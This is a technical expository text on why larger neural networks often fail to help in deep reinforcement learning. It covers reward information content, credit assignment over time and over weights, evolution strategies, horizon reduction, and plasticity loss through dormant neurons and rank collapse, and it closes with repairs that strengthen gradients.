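An agent's observations contain far more data than its rewards. A grey Atari frame of 80 by 80 pixels takes 51,200 bits to store at 8 bits per pixel, while a reward that can be positive, negative or zero carries at most 1.6 bits. Much of each frame is repetitive or irrelevant to the game, but successive frames also show where the ball is and how it moves.

The policy gradient uses the frame, since the action probabilities depend on it, but it has no target for the frame's contents. Nothing in the objective encourages the network to learn a feature that would help predict the next frame but has not yet affected the reward. Schulman therefore limits the one-bit claim to policy gradients and notes that an agent that also learns to predict its observations might extract much more from each episode.

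Training a language model from reward can discard information in the same way. A program that fails a test often produces an error message, which a pass-or-fail reward reduces to a zero. The method in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the model its failed attempt and the feedback, and records how the token probabilities change. It then trains the model to produce the improved probabilities without seeing the feedback. Applied to one hard question at a time with pass-or-fail rewards, the method was as likely to find a solution as repeated sampling with three times as many attempts.

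### Rare successes

A few rewards can be very informative even when the average reward carries almost zero bits. If an agent succeeds once in a million attempts, the average reward carries about 0.00002 bits, but the one success carries 20 bits, as much as a label would. According to *sft v rl*, the researcher Rishabh Agarwal raised this point in the debate over Schulman's count, arguing that confirming a very rare solution should change the weights more than confirming a common one. However, the agent may need a million attempts to find that solution, while a human expert can supply it at once.

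Even then, the agent may fail to use what it finds. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues planted random two-digit codes, each carrying 6.6 bits, in the training data. The model could not work out the codes from the question, so it had to memorise them. Training on labels stored 92% of this information, and GRPO stored none. The model made 1,536 attempts at each of the most frequent codes and guessed each one correctly between 0 and 10 times.

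An ideal learner would have known a code for certain after guessing it correctly once. The model guessed one code correctly 10 times, but GRPO reduced the bits needed to encode it by only about 0.5, which still left it less likely than under a uniform guess. In this case, GRPO wasted most of the information in the rewards it received.

### Few bits, but relevant ones

Some bits are worth more to an agent than others, which a count of bits ignores. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) explains this by contrasting an agent with a communication channel. Engineers want a channel to transmit as many bits per second as possible, but for an agent information is only a means to reward.

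A July 2026 reply to the bit-counting argument uses this difference to explain why reward training can work so quickly. Reward training can take a language model from barely managing a task to solving it almost every time in a few hundred or a few thousand updates, and sometimes produces clear gains in ten. Ten updates of text prediction achieve almost nothing, although they supply far more bits. The proposed explanation is that most prediction bits have little to do with the task, whereas the few reward bits all depend on success. Predicting a particular word in the middle of a solution usually makes no difference to whether the solution is right, so the resulting gradients are mostly noise for that task.

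That last claim is a little too strong, because a correct solution can fail over a formatting mistake and a wrong one can reach the right answer by luck. The reply also points out that training a model to predict its own successful solutions works less well than a policy gradient, even though it provides a loss on every token. Another possible explanation for this comes from Thinking Machines, which found that training a model on its own unselected answers made it worse at following instructions, and suggested that small random differences between batches gradually pull the model away from its original behaviour. The company's teacher experiment fits the reply well, though. When every token's score concerned the task, the denser signal worked much better, so the number of bits still matters once they are relevant.

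With prior knowledge, a learner can learn more from each bit of feedback. *Leveraged Learning* (Chernowitz, 2026) gives a small example with two yes-or-no questions. A learner who knows nothing about the answers needs to be told both, but one who already knows that they differ can deduce the second from the first, so one bit of feedback answers both questions. A pretrained language model may be in a similar position, since it already has many of the skills that a solution requires and a reward may only have to show which of them to use.

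An agent that starts from random weights has no such knowledge, and the July 2026 reply keeps the original argument for this case. Rewards must supply everything the agent learns, including how to interpret the screen. According to the reply, this is why Atari agents needed so much more play than people do, and why adding weights helped them much less than it helped language models. The argument is plausible for agents with little experience or very sparse rewards. However, it doesn't set a fixed limit on network size, because more experience brings more rewards. For example, AdA's smaller teacher trained from scratch with 23 million Transformer weights.

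## Finding which actions and which weights earned the reward

Ha and Schmidhuber's sentence about millions of weights combines two problems. The first, credit over time, is working out which of the many actions in an episode earned the reward. The second, credit over weights, is working out how each weight should change to make those actions more likely. Adding weights to a network enlarges only the second problem, because the episode stays the same length and its rewards arrive just as late.

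Policy-gradient agents already solve the second problem well with backpropagation. One backward pass takes about twice as much computation as choosing the action did, and it computes the gradient exactly for a network of any size. If the estimated advantage of an action is right, a hundred million weights can all move in a useful direction at once, as they do in an image classifier, but a wrong estimate moves them all in a harmful direction.

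### Search without gradients

Black-box search, such as Mania and colleagues' random search, doesn't use backpropagation. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks in a similar way in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. Their method adds fresh random noise to all the weights for each episode, then moves the weights towards the noise that scored well. The only feedback is one score for a whole set of weights over a whole episode, so both credit problems arise at once, and the number of weights directly affects how hard the search is.

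Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculate how much it matters. They split each update into a signal, which is movement along the true gradient, and noise, which is movement at right angles to it. In the simplest case, where the reward changes linearly with the weights, the typical sizes of the two have this ratio:

noise / signal = √((d − 1) / N)

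Here d is the number of weights and N is the number of trials per update. With 30 trials, the ratio is about 5 for the 888-entry table that controlled Mania and colleagues' Ant, 183 for a network with a million weights, and 15,000 for one with 7 billion. The ratio stays constant only if the number of trials grows in proportion to the number of weights.

Ha and Schmidhuber's claim therefore applies better to black-box search than to the policy gradient. They trained their controller with an evolution strategy that works well for up to a few thousand weights, so it made sense to keep the controller small.

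Even for black-box search, the number of weights can be a poor guide to difficulty. Salimans and colleagues describe a linear model that receives every input twice and so has twice as many weights. The problem is no harder, and the evolution strategy behaves identically once the noise and the step size are halved. Difficulty depends on how many independent directions in weight space affect the reward. On Atari, the larger of the two network sizes they tried gave slightly better results on average.

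Pretrained language models are an extreme case. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) fine-tunes models with billions of weights using 30 trials per update. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more for models with millions of weights or fewer. Dailey and colleagues repeated this with a 7-billion-weight model on small Sudoku and arithmetic puzzles. For long stretches, all 30 altered models scored worse than the model they came from, yet that model kept improving. Their relative scores still indicated which directions were better, and averaging over the trials reduced the noise. Much of the remaining noise does little harm because a small step at right angles to the gradient barely changes the reward.

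*Hyper-ES* (2026) warns that repeated movement in unrelated directions can still accumulate, carrying a model far from its pretrained weights and making training unstable. Starting from random weights also seems to take many more trials. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) describes pretraining a language model with evolution strategies, which was feasible only with very large numbers of trials per update.

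### Noise in the policy gradient

Backpropagation needs a learning signal for each action, and the return is a noisy one. Suppose an episode has T steps, and the reward at each step depends only on chance and on the action taken there. If the rewards are independent and have equal variance, the return, which is their sum, has T times the variance of a single reward. Only 1/T of that variance comes from the step where a particular action was taken, and the rest is noise from the other T − 1 steps.

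Suppose that at one step, the better of two actions raises the reward by one standard deviation. An agent that tries each action in half its episodes needs about 16T episodes before the difference in average return is twice its standard error, which is 16 episodes if T is 1 and 16,000 if T is 1,000.

Salimans and colleagues compare policy gradients with evolution strategies. When single actions have little correlation with the return, the variance of the policy gradient grows almost in proportion to T, the number of steps in an episode, even if the variance of the return stays the same. This happens because the policy gradient draws a random action at every step, and each draw adds noise to the update. An evolution strategy draws its noise once per episode, so extra steps don't increase the variance in this way. On Pong, an agent trained with an evolution strategy learned about equally fast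 whether it acted on every frame or only on every second, third or fourth frame. Across 51 Atari games, the evolution strategy beat A3C, a policy-gradient method, on 23 and did worse on 28, and it used about three times as many frames as A3C.

The simplest way to reduce noise in the policy gradient is to ignore rewards that came before the action, since the action cannot have caused them. In the example above, this removes about half the noise on average. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

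Subtracting a baseline from the return also reduces noise in the policy gradient. Suppose the agent chooses left or right with equal probability, left always returns 101, and right always returns 99. The policy gradient multiplies the return by ½ after a left move and by −½ after a right move to get the change in the score for "left". The score therefore changes by +50.5 or −49.5. The average change is +0.5, but the agent needs many episodes to estimate it accurately. With a baseline of 100, the returns become +1 and −1, so the score changes by exactly that average, +0.5, after either move.

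A baseline may depend on the state but not on the action. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the reason in one line:

Σₐ b(s) ∇π(a | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

Action probabilities always add up to one, so the baseline b(s)'s effects on the updates for different actions cancel out on average. The usual baseline is the value function V(s). For robots that move several joints at once, *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines* (2018) proposes a separate baseline for each joint that also depends on the other joints' actions.

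Subtracting V(s) does not remove the noise from later rewards. To do that, the agent can replace those rewards with the value function's estimate of them:

δ = r + γ V(s′) − V(s)

This is the temporal-difference error, a one-step estimate of the advantage. In the example with T independent rewards, if the value function were perfect and γ were 1, this error would depend only on the reward at the current step. The agent would then need 16 episodes, regardless of their length. In practice, the agent also has to learn the value function, and any mistake in V(s′) distorts the policy update.

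*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) introduced a compromise that many agents now use, a weighted average of estimates that include one, two, three or more steps of real reward before relying on the value function. A setting between 0 and 1 determines the weights. Raising it reduces the effect of mistakes in the value function but adds noise.

Better advantage estimates may also make larger networks more useful. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) found that a method that learns the advantage directly scaled well with network capacity on Atari. But the agent also learns a model of how the game changes, so better credit assignment may not explain the whole result.

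### Finding a first reward

Reducing noise does not help an agent that has not yet received a reward, so *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists delayed and sparse rewards as separate difficulties.

Suppose an episode has 20 steps with two choices at each, and only one exact sequence earns a reward. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences, so random play succeeds about once in a million episodes and needs about 727,000 episodes for an even chance of at least one success. Until the first success, every return is zero. Once the value function has learned to predict zero, every advantage is also zero, and so is the policy gradient. An evolution strategy does no better, because all its trials get the same score.

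A table with 20 entries could store the answer, but neither that table nor a network with a billion weights can learn it from reward before the first success. If each correct choice earned its own reward, one episode would reveal the whole sequence. The large game-playing agents avoided this problem because their training included rewards for intermediate events, imitation of human players, or tasks of suitable difficulty.

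### Errors that build up over long horizons

Errors in bootstrapped targets can add up from one step to the next. If every target is too high by 0.01 on top of the error it inherits from the next state, the value of a state 1,000 steps from the end is too high by 10. Random errors partly cancel, but an agent that always chooses the action with the highest estimate tends to choose overestimates. Discounting with γ at 0.99 keeps the accumulated error in this example from exceeding 1, but it also shrinks a reward 1,000 steps away to 0.00004 of its value.

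In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether this accumulation explains why some agents stop improving. They studied offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour without acting during training. If the recordings cover the task well, the agent does not have to find its first reward by luck.

One of their tests, a combination lock, resembles the 20-step example. The lock has H states in a row, with two actions in each. The right action moves the agent forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Each step costs one point until the agent reaches the end. Park and colleagues varied H from 256 to 4,096 and gave the agents data that covered the lock evenly. They compared the usual DQN, whose targets use one real reward before the next estimate, with a version that uses 64. In the longest lock,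 information from the end has to pass through about 4,096 estimates to reach the start with the usual DQN, but only about 64 with the other version.

The one-step agent's performance fell faster than the 64-step agent's as the lock grew longer. Both agents matched their own training targets about equally well, but the one-step agent's estimates were much further from the true values, and the errors grew with distance from the end. A low training loss therefore did not mean the agent had learned the right values. Making the network larger or the updates smaller helped the one-step agent little or not at all. The 64-step agent did much better with a network of the default size, so a shortage of weights does not explain the one-step agent's worse performance.

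### Longer tasks and a billion steps of data

Park and colleagues then used four simulated robot tasks. In one, a robot arm rearranges eight cubes. In two others, the arm solves versions of the puzzle Lights Out with 20 and 24 buttons. In the fourth, a humanoid walks through a giant maze. The agent is given a goal, and its reward depends only on whether it reaches that goal. To leave out other difficulties, the team replaced camera images with compact measurements and removed test goals unlike those in the data. Scripted policies generated up to a billion steps of data per task, about 1,000 times the size of the usual data sets.

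Four standard methods, three that used reinforcement learning and one that imitated the recorded behaviour, trained networks with four layers of 1,024 units on datasets of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion steps. All of them failed completely on one of the four tasks, which had eight cubes, and several stopped improving well below a 100% success rate. They generally improved with more data on easier versions of the tasks with two cubes or 16 buttons.

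Larger networks did not solve the problem. The team took a version of Soft Actor-Critic that stays close to the recorded behaviour and made its networks up to 35 times larger, with 591 million weights. Training took eight days. Performance improved somewhat on some tasks, but often levelled off, sometimes fell, and remained poor with eight cubes. Transformers, larger batches, smaller learning rates and training for five times as long did not solve the problem either.

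Using several real rewards in each target, as in the lock test, substantially improved results on many tasks without changing the size of the networks. Splitting the policy in two helped on a different set of tasks, including the one with eight cubes. A high-level policy chooses a subgoal a limited number of steps away, and a low-level policy chooses the actions that lead there. Park and colleagues combined both ideas in a method called SHARSA, which proposes several subgoals by imitating the data, uses a value function to choose the best, and imitates recorded behaviour to reach it. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, although they did not master all of them.

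These results support the part of Ha and Schmidhuber's claim that concerns time, because shortening the chain of estimates helped much more than adding weights. But bootstrapping cannot be the whole explanation, because the imitation method, which uses no value function or reward, also failed with eight cubes. Park and colleagues suggest that the right action for a distant goal is itself hard to learn, since it can depend on the layout of the whole environment. Splitting the policy makes the right action easier to learn, even when imitation provides a label for every action.

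### What a shorter horizon can miss

Shortening the horizon can also change what the agent learns. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) constructs small tasks in which a shorter horizon leads to the wrong policy. Suppose a greedy action earns 1 point at each of ten steps and then causes a penalty of 100, while a patient action earns nothing and avoids the penalty. A learner that adds up only the first ten rewards will choose the greedy action no matter how much data it has.

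Park and colleagues' multi-step targets avoid this mistake if the value estimate at the end of each segment includes the penalty. But they take the recorded actions within a segment as given, so the resulting estimate is too low if those actions were poor. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method implicitly assumes near-optimal behaviour over short stretches.

Some of the cost of a long horizon remains whatever the method. Barua and Khodadadian (2026), in *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient*, study problems small enough to solve with a table instead of a neural network. The learner knows the rewards and may try any action in any state as often as it likes, so it has no trouble finding rewards. With S states, A actions and H steps, the number of trials needed to come within ε of the best return still grows as:

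S A H⁴ / ε²

No algorithm can beat this bound in the worst case, and a form of policy gradient matches it up to logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the trials needed by 16, or by 4 if the tolerated error doubles along with the largest possible return. The bound covers problems where an action's effects can differ at every step, which makes them harder than many real tasks. It has no term for network size because the setting doesn't include a network.

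### A network that could track the state but did not learn to

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) compares labels and reward as training signals for the same kind of network. Each task has a hidden state that changes with every incoming symbol. In the parity task, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the state is whether the number of 1s is even or odd. At each step, the agent has a 50% chance of choosing the symbol, and otherwise the program draws one at random. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, which it has to work out from the symbols and remember. Training episodes last 4 to 32 steps, and the only reward comes at the end. In the parity task, the reward is 1 if the final count is even and 0 if it is odd.

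The best possible policy earns this reward 75% of the time. In half the episodes the agent controls the last symbol, and if it knows the state it can always make the count even. In the other half the last symbol is random, so the agent succeeds half the time. Allchin reports all rewards as a share of the best possible, so random play, which succeeds 50% of the time, scores 0.67. In a second task, called mod 3, the agent succeeds if the symbols form a binary number divisible by three, and random play scores 0.48.

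The main network is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which updates a memory after each symbol. When Allchin trained it on labels of the true state, it identified the state with an accuracy of 1.00, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. It therefore had enough capacity for the task.

To find out what the network had learned from reward, Allchin trained a probe, a linear classifier, to predict the hidden state from the network's features. The probe gap is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state, so a gap of zero means the probe detected no information about the hidden state.

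Allchin compared two algorithms. A2C is a basic policy gradient with a value function as its baseline. The stronger one was PPO, which reuses each batch of episodes several times while limiting how far the policy moves, and which here also used generalised advantage estimation. Each algorithm ran in two versions, one that credited every step with the full final reward and one that discounted the reward for earlier steps. The averages over five random seeds were:

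| Training | Parity: reward | Parity: probe gap | Mod 3: reward | Mod 3: probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
| A2C, full reward | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| A2C, discounted | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| PPO, full reward | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| PPO, discounted | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Labels | – | 0.46 | – | 0.60 |

With the full reward at every step, A2C did no better than random play on parity and barely better on mod 3, and its probe stayed at chance. PPO did better on both tasks, although its results varied widely between seeds and its probe gaps were well below those from labels. Labels supply far more information than a single reward per episode, so the comparison with labels does not isolate credit assignment. Comparing A2C with PPO is more useful because both received the same kind of reward, so A2C's failure was not simply due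 to a lack of information in the reward.

### More training, denser rewards and added predictions

Allchin next gave A2C five times as much training, with ten seeds. On mod 3, the reward rose from 0.51 to 0.95 and the probe gap from 0.02 to 0.34, so the earlier failure was due to too little training. On parity, the reward stayed at 0.67 and the probe gap at 0.02.

A possible explanation is that chance erases the effect of early actions in the parity task. After a single random symbol, even and odd are equally likely, whatever the agent did before. Unless the agent responds to later symbols, an early action can affect the reward only if the agent controls every remaining step, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening with ten steps left. An agent that tracked the count could correct it on the last step, but one that has not yet learned to track it gets almost no signal from its early actions.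 Allchin presents this as a possible mechanism, not a proof that learning is impossible, and PPO did make some progress.

Rewards at every step helped much more. Allchin calculated the chance of success from each hidden state under the best possible play and rewarded the agent for increasing that chance. The probe gaps rose to 0.30 on parity and 0.35 on mod 3, about the same as when an auxiliary loss trained the network to predict the true state. A reward that immediately showed whether an action had helped could therefore teach the network to track the state.

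PPO learned less of the state when the counter was harder. In the general version of the task, the binary number must be divisible by k. Allchin measured PPO's probe gap as a share of the gap reached with the auxiliary loss on the true state. The share was 83% for k = 2, 99% for k = 3, between 52% and 61% for 5, 7 and 9, and 31% for 11. The decline is uneven, and there were only five seeds for each value. However, the network could learn all of these counters perfectly from labels.

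The loss on the true state requires labels that an agent would not normally have. Allchin therefore also tested losses that train the network to predict only what the agent can observe. Predicting the current symbol did not help on parity or mod 3 and sometimes lowered the reward. In another test, on mod 5, the agent saw an extra symbol at each step that revealed the hidden state with probability β and was otherwise random. The auxiliary loss trained the network to predict the extra symbol before seeing it.

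With β at zero, the extra symbol was pure noise, so predicting it taught the network nothing about the state. The reward was 0.50 and the probe gap 0.14, about the same as without the extra symbol. With β at 0.1, they rose to 0.93 and 0.47. Most of this improvement came from the more informative observations, since the agent reached 0.90 and 0.38 without the prediction loss. The loss made more difference on sequences of 65 to 128 steps, where it raised the reward from 0.61 to 0.80.

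Allchin also generated 153 random tasks to see which kinds were hard to learn. In 103 of them, no symbol leads from two different states to the same one, so the network has to keep track of the whole sequence, as it does for parity. PPO failed to learn most of the recoverable state in 86 of these, compared with 20 of the 50 other tasks. Seven tasks derived from records of real processes, such as loan applications and hospital billing, were of the easier kind, and the agent learned all of them.

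The study has one author, and its main network has only about 63,000 weights. Nearly all the tasks are synthetic, and the designed ones have at most 11 states. Allchin did not test a larger GRU, so the results do not show whether extra weights would make the state easier or harder to learn from reward.

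## Why larger networks degrade when data and targets keep changing

Bjorck and colleagues' larger heads did worse than the small ones, but one constraint on the weights was enough to fix this, which suggests a problem with optimisation. Neither scarce information nor the difficulty of tracing rewards to actions explains the result. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the problem a network has to solve (non-stationarity), whereas supervised training keeps it fixed, and these changes often harm larger networks more.

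### Changing data and changing targets

*The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of change during training. The data change with the agent's policy, and bootstrapped targets change with the network's own estimates. Many agents compute targets with a delayed copy of the network, which slows changes in them but does not stop them.

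Many agents also keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which they draw training examples. This smooths out changes in the data, but at a price. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity*, describe how the contents of the buffer change:

μₖ₊₁ = k/(k + 1) × μₖ + 1/(k + 1) × dₖ₊₁

Here μₖ is the mix of situations in the buffer after k episodes, and dₖ₊₁ is what the next episode adds. The thousandth episode makes up 0.1% of the mix. If the network has already fitted the older data and the targets don't change, the new episode's gradient starts at a thousandth of the size it would have if the network trained on that episode alone. Wu and colleagues therefore sampled recent experience more often, which improved results with three algorithms. But this dilution affects small and large networks alike, so it cannot by itself explain why the small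 ones do better.

### How new targets damage a network

When the targets change, a network starts from the weights it learned on the old targets. Wu and colleagues explain that a large enough network with random starting weights can almost certainly fit whatever targets it receives, but that training on earlier targets removes this guarantee.

One possible problem is that gradients become too small or too large as they pass back through many layers. To compute the gradient for an early layer, backpropagation multiplies together a matrix for each later layer, and each matrix can shrink or enlarge the result. If each layer shrinks the gradient to 70% of its size, about 34% remains after three layers and less than 3% after ten, whereas growth to 130% at each layer makes it about 14 times as large after ten. Designers choose random starting weights that keep these scaling factors close to one,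 but training can move them away. Researchers usually measure the gradient's overall size by its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared gradients of all the weights.

Units can also stop responding. Most of these networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A unit with a negative input passes no gradient back. A sudden change in the targets causes large errors and therefore large updates, and one of these updates may leave a unit with a negative input for every observation. Its weights then receive no gradient that could make the unit active again. With fixed labels, large errors occur mostly at the start of training, but changing targets keep causing them. Gradient maps in *Neuroplastic Expansion in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) show that a network with many inactive units passes back a much weaker gradient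 than a normal network given the same data.

Sokar and colleagues score each neuron i by comparing its activity with the average in its layer:

sᵢ = (average of |hᵢ|) / (average of |h| over all neurons in the layer)

The h's are the neurons' outputs, averaged over many observations. A neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold, such as 0.1. The share of dormant neurons measures how much of the network has become nearly inactive.

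Active neurons may still duplicate one another, which lowers the effective rank of their outputs. The last hidden layer's outputs, called features, form a table with a row for each of many states and a column for each feature. The table's singular values measure how much the features vary along each independent direction. The effective rank is the smallest number of singular values that make up at least 99% of the sum of them all. If four features have singular values of 60, 39.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the effective rank is 2, because the first two make up 99.5%. Since the value estimate is a weighted sum of the features, a low rank limits the patterns of values that the last layer can produce.

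The overall result is plasticity loss, a reduced ability to learn new things. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023) defines it for a network trained on a series of equally hard tasks, with the same number of updates for each. The network is losing plasticity if its error at the end of a task rises from one task to the next.

### Rank collapse

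In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues trained DQN on recorded Atari play and tracked the effective rank of its 512 features. After an initial period the rank fell, often to between 20 and 100, and scores generally fell with it. Four times as much data did not prevent this. In agents that collected their own data, more updates per step made the rank fall sooner.

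The link between rank and score is a correlation, but Kumar and colleagues also ran controlled tests to find what makes the rank fall. The rank fell even when the agent only evaluated a fixed policy. In a small grid world, it fell even when they gave the network new random weights before each round of targets. It did not fall when they replaced bootstrapped targets with observed returns, so bootstrapping was the cause in these tests. Since new weights did not prevent the fall, the damage must have passed from one network to the next through the targets.

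Their mathematical model suggests how. In each round, the new estimate combines the reward with a reduced copy of the previous estimate. If a share s of some pattern in the values survives each round, the pattern's total after k rounds is:

1 + s + s² + … + sᵏ⁻¹

After one round, a pattern with s = 0.9 and one with s = 0.5 both have a total of 1. After ten rounds, their totals are 6.5 and 2.0. The patterns that survive best make up a growing share of the sum, so fewer directions account for 99% of it.

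### Too much training on early experience

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues tested an extreme case of overfitting to early data. They let a Soft Actor-Critic agent collect 100 steps of experience with a simulated four-legged robot, updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps, and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered almost a million steps later.

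In a second experiment, an agent that made nine updates per step instead of the usual one also did badly. To check whether its poor play had produced useless data, the team gave that agent's replay buffer to an identical agent with new random weights. The new agent's returns quickly rose to nearly the best possible, so the data were good enough and the fault was in the first agent's trained network.

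Resetting some or all of a network's layers to random weights at regular intervals, while keeping the replay buffer, raised the SPR agent's human-normalised score on Atari 100k from 38% to 48%. On simulated robot tasks, it raised Soft Actor-Critic's average score from 501 to 656. These experiments manipulated the amount of early training and the weights themselves, so they are good evidence that a network's history can impair its ability to learn. They did not test whether the effect is stronger in larger networks.

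### Dormant neurons

Sokar and colleagues found that the share of dormant neurons rose steadily as DQN agents trained on Atari games. To test whether non-stationarity was a cause, they used supervised learning on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The number of dormant neurons fell during training when the labels stayed fixed, but rose when the team shuffled the labels from time to time, with a jump at each shuffle.

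Sokar and colleagues then tested the effects of changing data and changing targets separately in a DQN agent. Dormant neurons still accumulated when the agent learned from a fixed set of recorded play, so changing data were not necessary. The number of dormant neurons fell when the agent had fixed random targets as well as fixed data. They conclude that moving targets are the main cause. This is compatible with the dilution effect that Wu and colleagues describe, because new data can lose influence on an agent without any neuron going dormant.

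Removing the dormant neurons made no difference to the agent's scores, so they had stopped contributing. To test whether such neurons hinder later learning, researchers trained a network with many of them to copy a good agent. Its performance got worse over time, while a network with new random weights kept improving. But the two networks differed in more than dormancy. Better evidence comes from ReDo, a method that regularly gives dormant neurons new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the network's output hardly changes. On 17 Atari games, ReDo improved DQN's scores and prevented the collapse that otherwise came with more frequent updates. Resetting the same number of randomly chosen neurons instead made performance collapse.

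However, making DQN's layers two or four times wider slightly improved the scores and left the share of dormant neurons about the same, so dormancy did not explain the effect of width.

### Symptoms that do not always agree

The measures often worsen when performance does, but *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes them only as "correlative indicators". Lewandowski and colleagues found exceptions to this pattern for several of the measures. They trained networks on 1,280 images of handwritten digits, shuffled the labels periodically, and varied only the function applied to each unit's output.

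Networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU, which lets a small part of negative inputs through, lost plasticity. But the leaky-ReLU network's updates grew larger over time, so shrinking updates could not explain its loss. A network with tanh kept learning each new set of labels even though its effective rank fell. With a penalty from Kumar and colleagues' work that keeps the rank high, the leaky-ReLU network's rank rose, but so did its error.

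Lewandowski and colleagues propose a different measure, the number of directions in which the loss surface curves when a new task begins. In their tests, this number fell whenever plasticity did, but that is also a correlation. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) reports a similar disagreement. Effective rank ordered the training methods correctly on one series of image tasks, but on another it diverged from a second common measure, the largest factor by which any layer can stretch its input.

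### Depth with fixed and shuffled labels

None of these experiments shows that changing targets harm large networks more than small ones. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, tested this directly by repeating the CIFAR-10 test with networks of nine sizes, from 2.4 million to 80 million weights. All had the same six-layer convolutional encoder, followed by dense layers, in which every unit connects to every output of the layer before. The nine sizes came from combining three depths and three widths for the dense layers.

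With fixed labels, shallow and deep networks both fitted the data well, and gradient norms stayed stable at every size. When the labels were periodically shuffled, the shallow networks partly recovered after each shuffle, while the deep ones collapsed. Under shuffling, gradient norms shrank as depth and width increased.

Changing targets alone made extra depth harmful in this experiment, which involved no reward, no exploration and no delay between an action and its result. The photographs stayed the same, so the experiment did not test the effect of changing data. A shuffle is also more abrupt than the gradual drift of bootstrapped targets, and probably harder to recover from.

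The team then trained networks in the same range of sizes on two Atari games with PQN, a simplified form of Q-learning. Only shallow networks reached high scores. In deeper ones, the gradient norm fell almost to zero, the share of dormant neurons rose, the effective rank fell, and the loss surface became nearly flat. Gradients also shrank with depth in DQN and Rainbow.

In the games, the team varied only network size, so the link between weak gradients and low scores is again a correlation. Low scores could even cause the weak gradients, because an agent that almost never scores has targets close to zero, and a network that predicts zero then makes only small errors. The CIFAR-10 test largely avoids this problem, because a network that fails to fit the new labels still has a large error.

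### Two repairs

If weak gradients cause the failures, strengthening them should help. The first repair, called multi-skip, sends the encoder's features directly to every dense layer instead of only the first. The gradient from each layer can then reach the encoder without passing through the others. In a network with five dense blocks, sending the features directly to all five instead of only the first raised the average human-normalised score over ten games from 25% to 58%.

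The second repair changes the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. A standard optimiser mainly uses the gradient g. A second-order optimiser also uses the curvature of the loss, in a matrix H:

θ ← θ − η H⁻¹ g

Here θ is the weights and η is the step size. Multiplying by H⁻¹ makes steps longer where the loss surface is flat and shorter where it curves sharply, so a weak gradient in a flat region can still produce a useful update. For 80 million weights, H would have 6.4 quadrillion entries. The team chose the Kron optimiser, which approximates H with products of much smaller matrices.

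On the ten games, either repair alone kept PQN learning at every depth and width tested, while the original agent soon collapsed as its network grew. With both repairs, PQN beat the original in 90% of 57 Atari games, with a median gain of 83.27%. The same changes, plus layer normalisation (which PQN already had), improved PPO in about 84% of games, with a median gain of 31.4%. The repairs also helped shallow networks, so these results do not measure how much network size hurt performance. The evidence on size comes from the ten-game comparison, which used three random seeds per setting.

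Of the eight or so simpler changes also tested, including other activation functions, weight penalties and learning-rate schedules, most left the agent close to random play on most of the ten games. A learning rate about ten times higher did better, averaging 16%, and it beat the two repairs on one game, Kung Fu Master. Larger steps can therefore make up for some of the loss, but far from all of it. Kron's main drawback is that it trains slowly, taking 7 hours 42 minutes on the largest network, compared with 1 hour 27 minutes for the usual optimiser.

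Multi-skip and Kron are very different fixes, and both raised gradients and scores, which makes the gradient explanation more convincing. But both change more than the gradients. Multi-skip also gives later layers direct access to the encoder's features, and Kron changes the direction of updates as well as their size.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues also applied the repairs to the offline methods that Park and colleagues had tested on long robot tasks. Several methods that had largely failed in the giant maze now came close to the best possible result. The recorded data were fixed, so changing data cannot have caused the original failures. The result suggests that poor optimisation partly caused failures that had seemed to come from long horizons.

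### The connection between encoder and dense layers

In *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar and Castro (2025) trace the problem to what they call the bottleneck, the connection between the convolutional encoder and the first dense layer. The encoder outputs a grid of features, and the usual design flattens this grid into a list and connects every entry to every unit of the dense layer. If the grid has 11 by 11 positions with 32 features at each, a dense layer of 512 units needs about 2 million connections, and one of 2,048 units needs 7.9 million.

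Making every layer of a Rainbow agent four times wider lowered its scores, and dormant neurons appeared mainly in the dense layers, with few in the encoder. Widening only the first dense layer until the network had as many weights as the fully widened one lowered the scores by almost the same amount.

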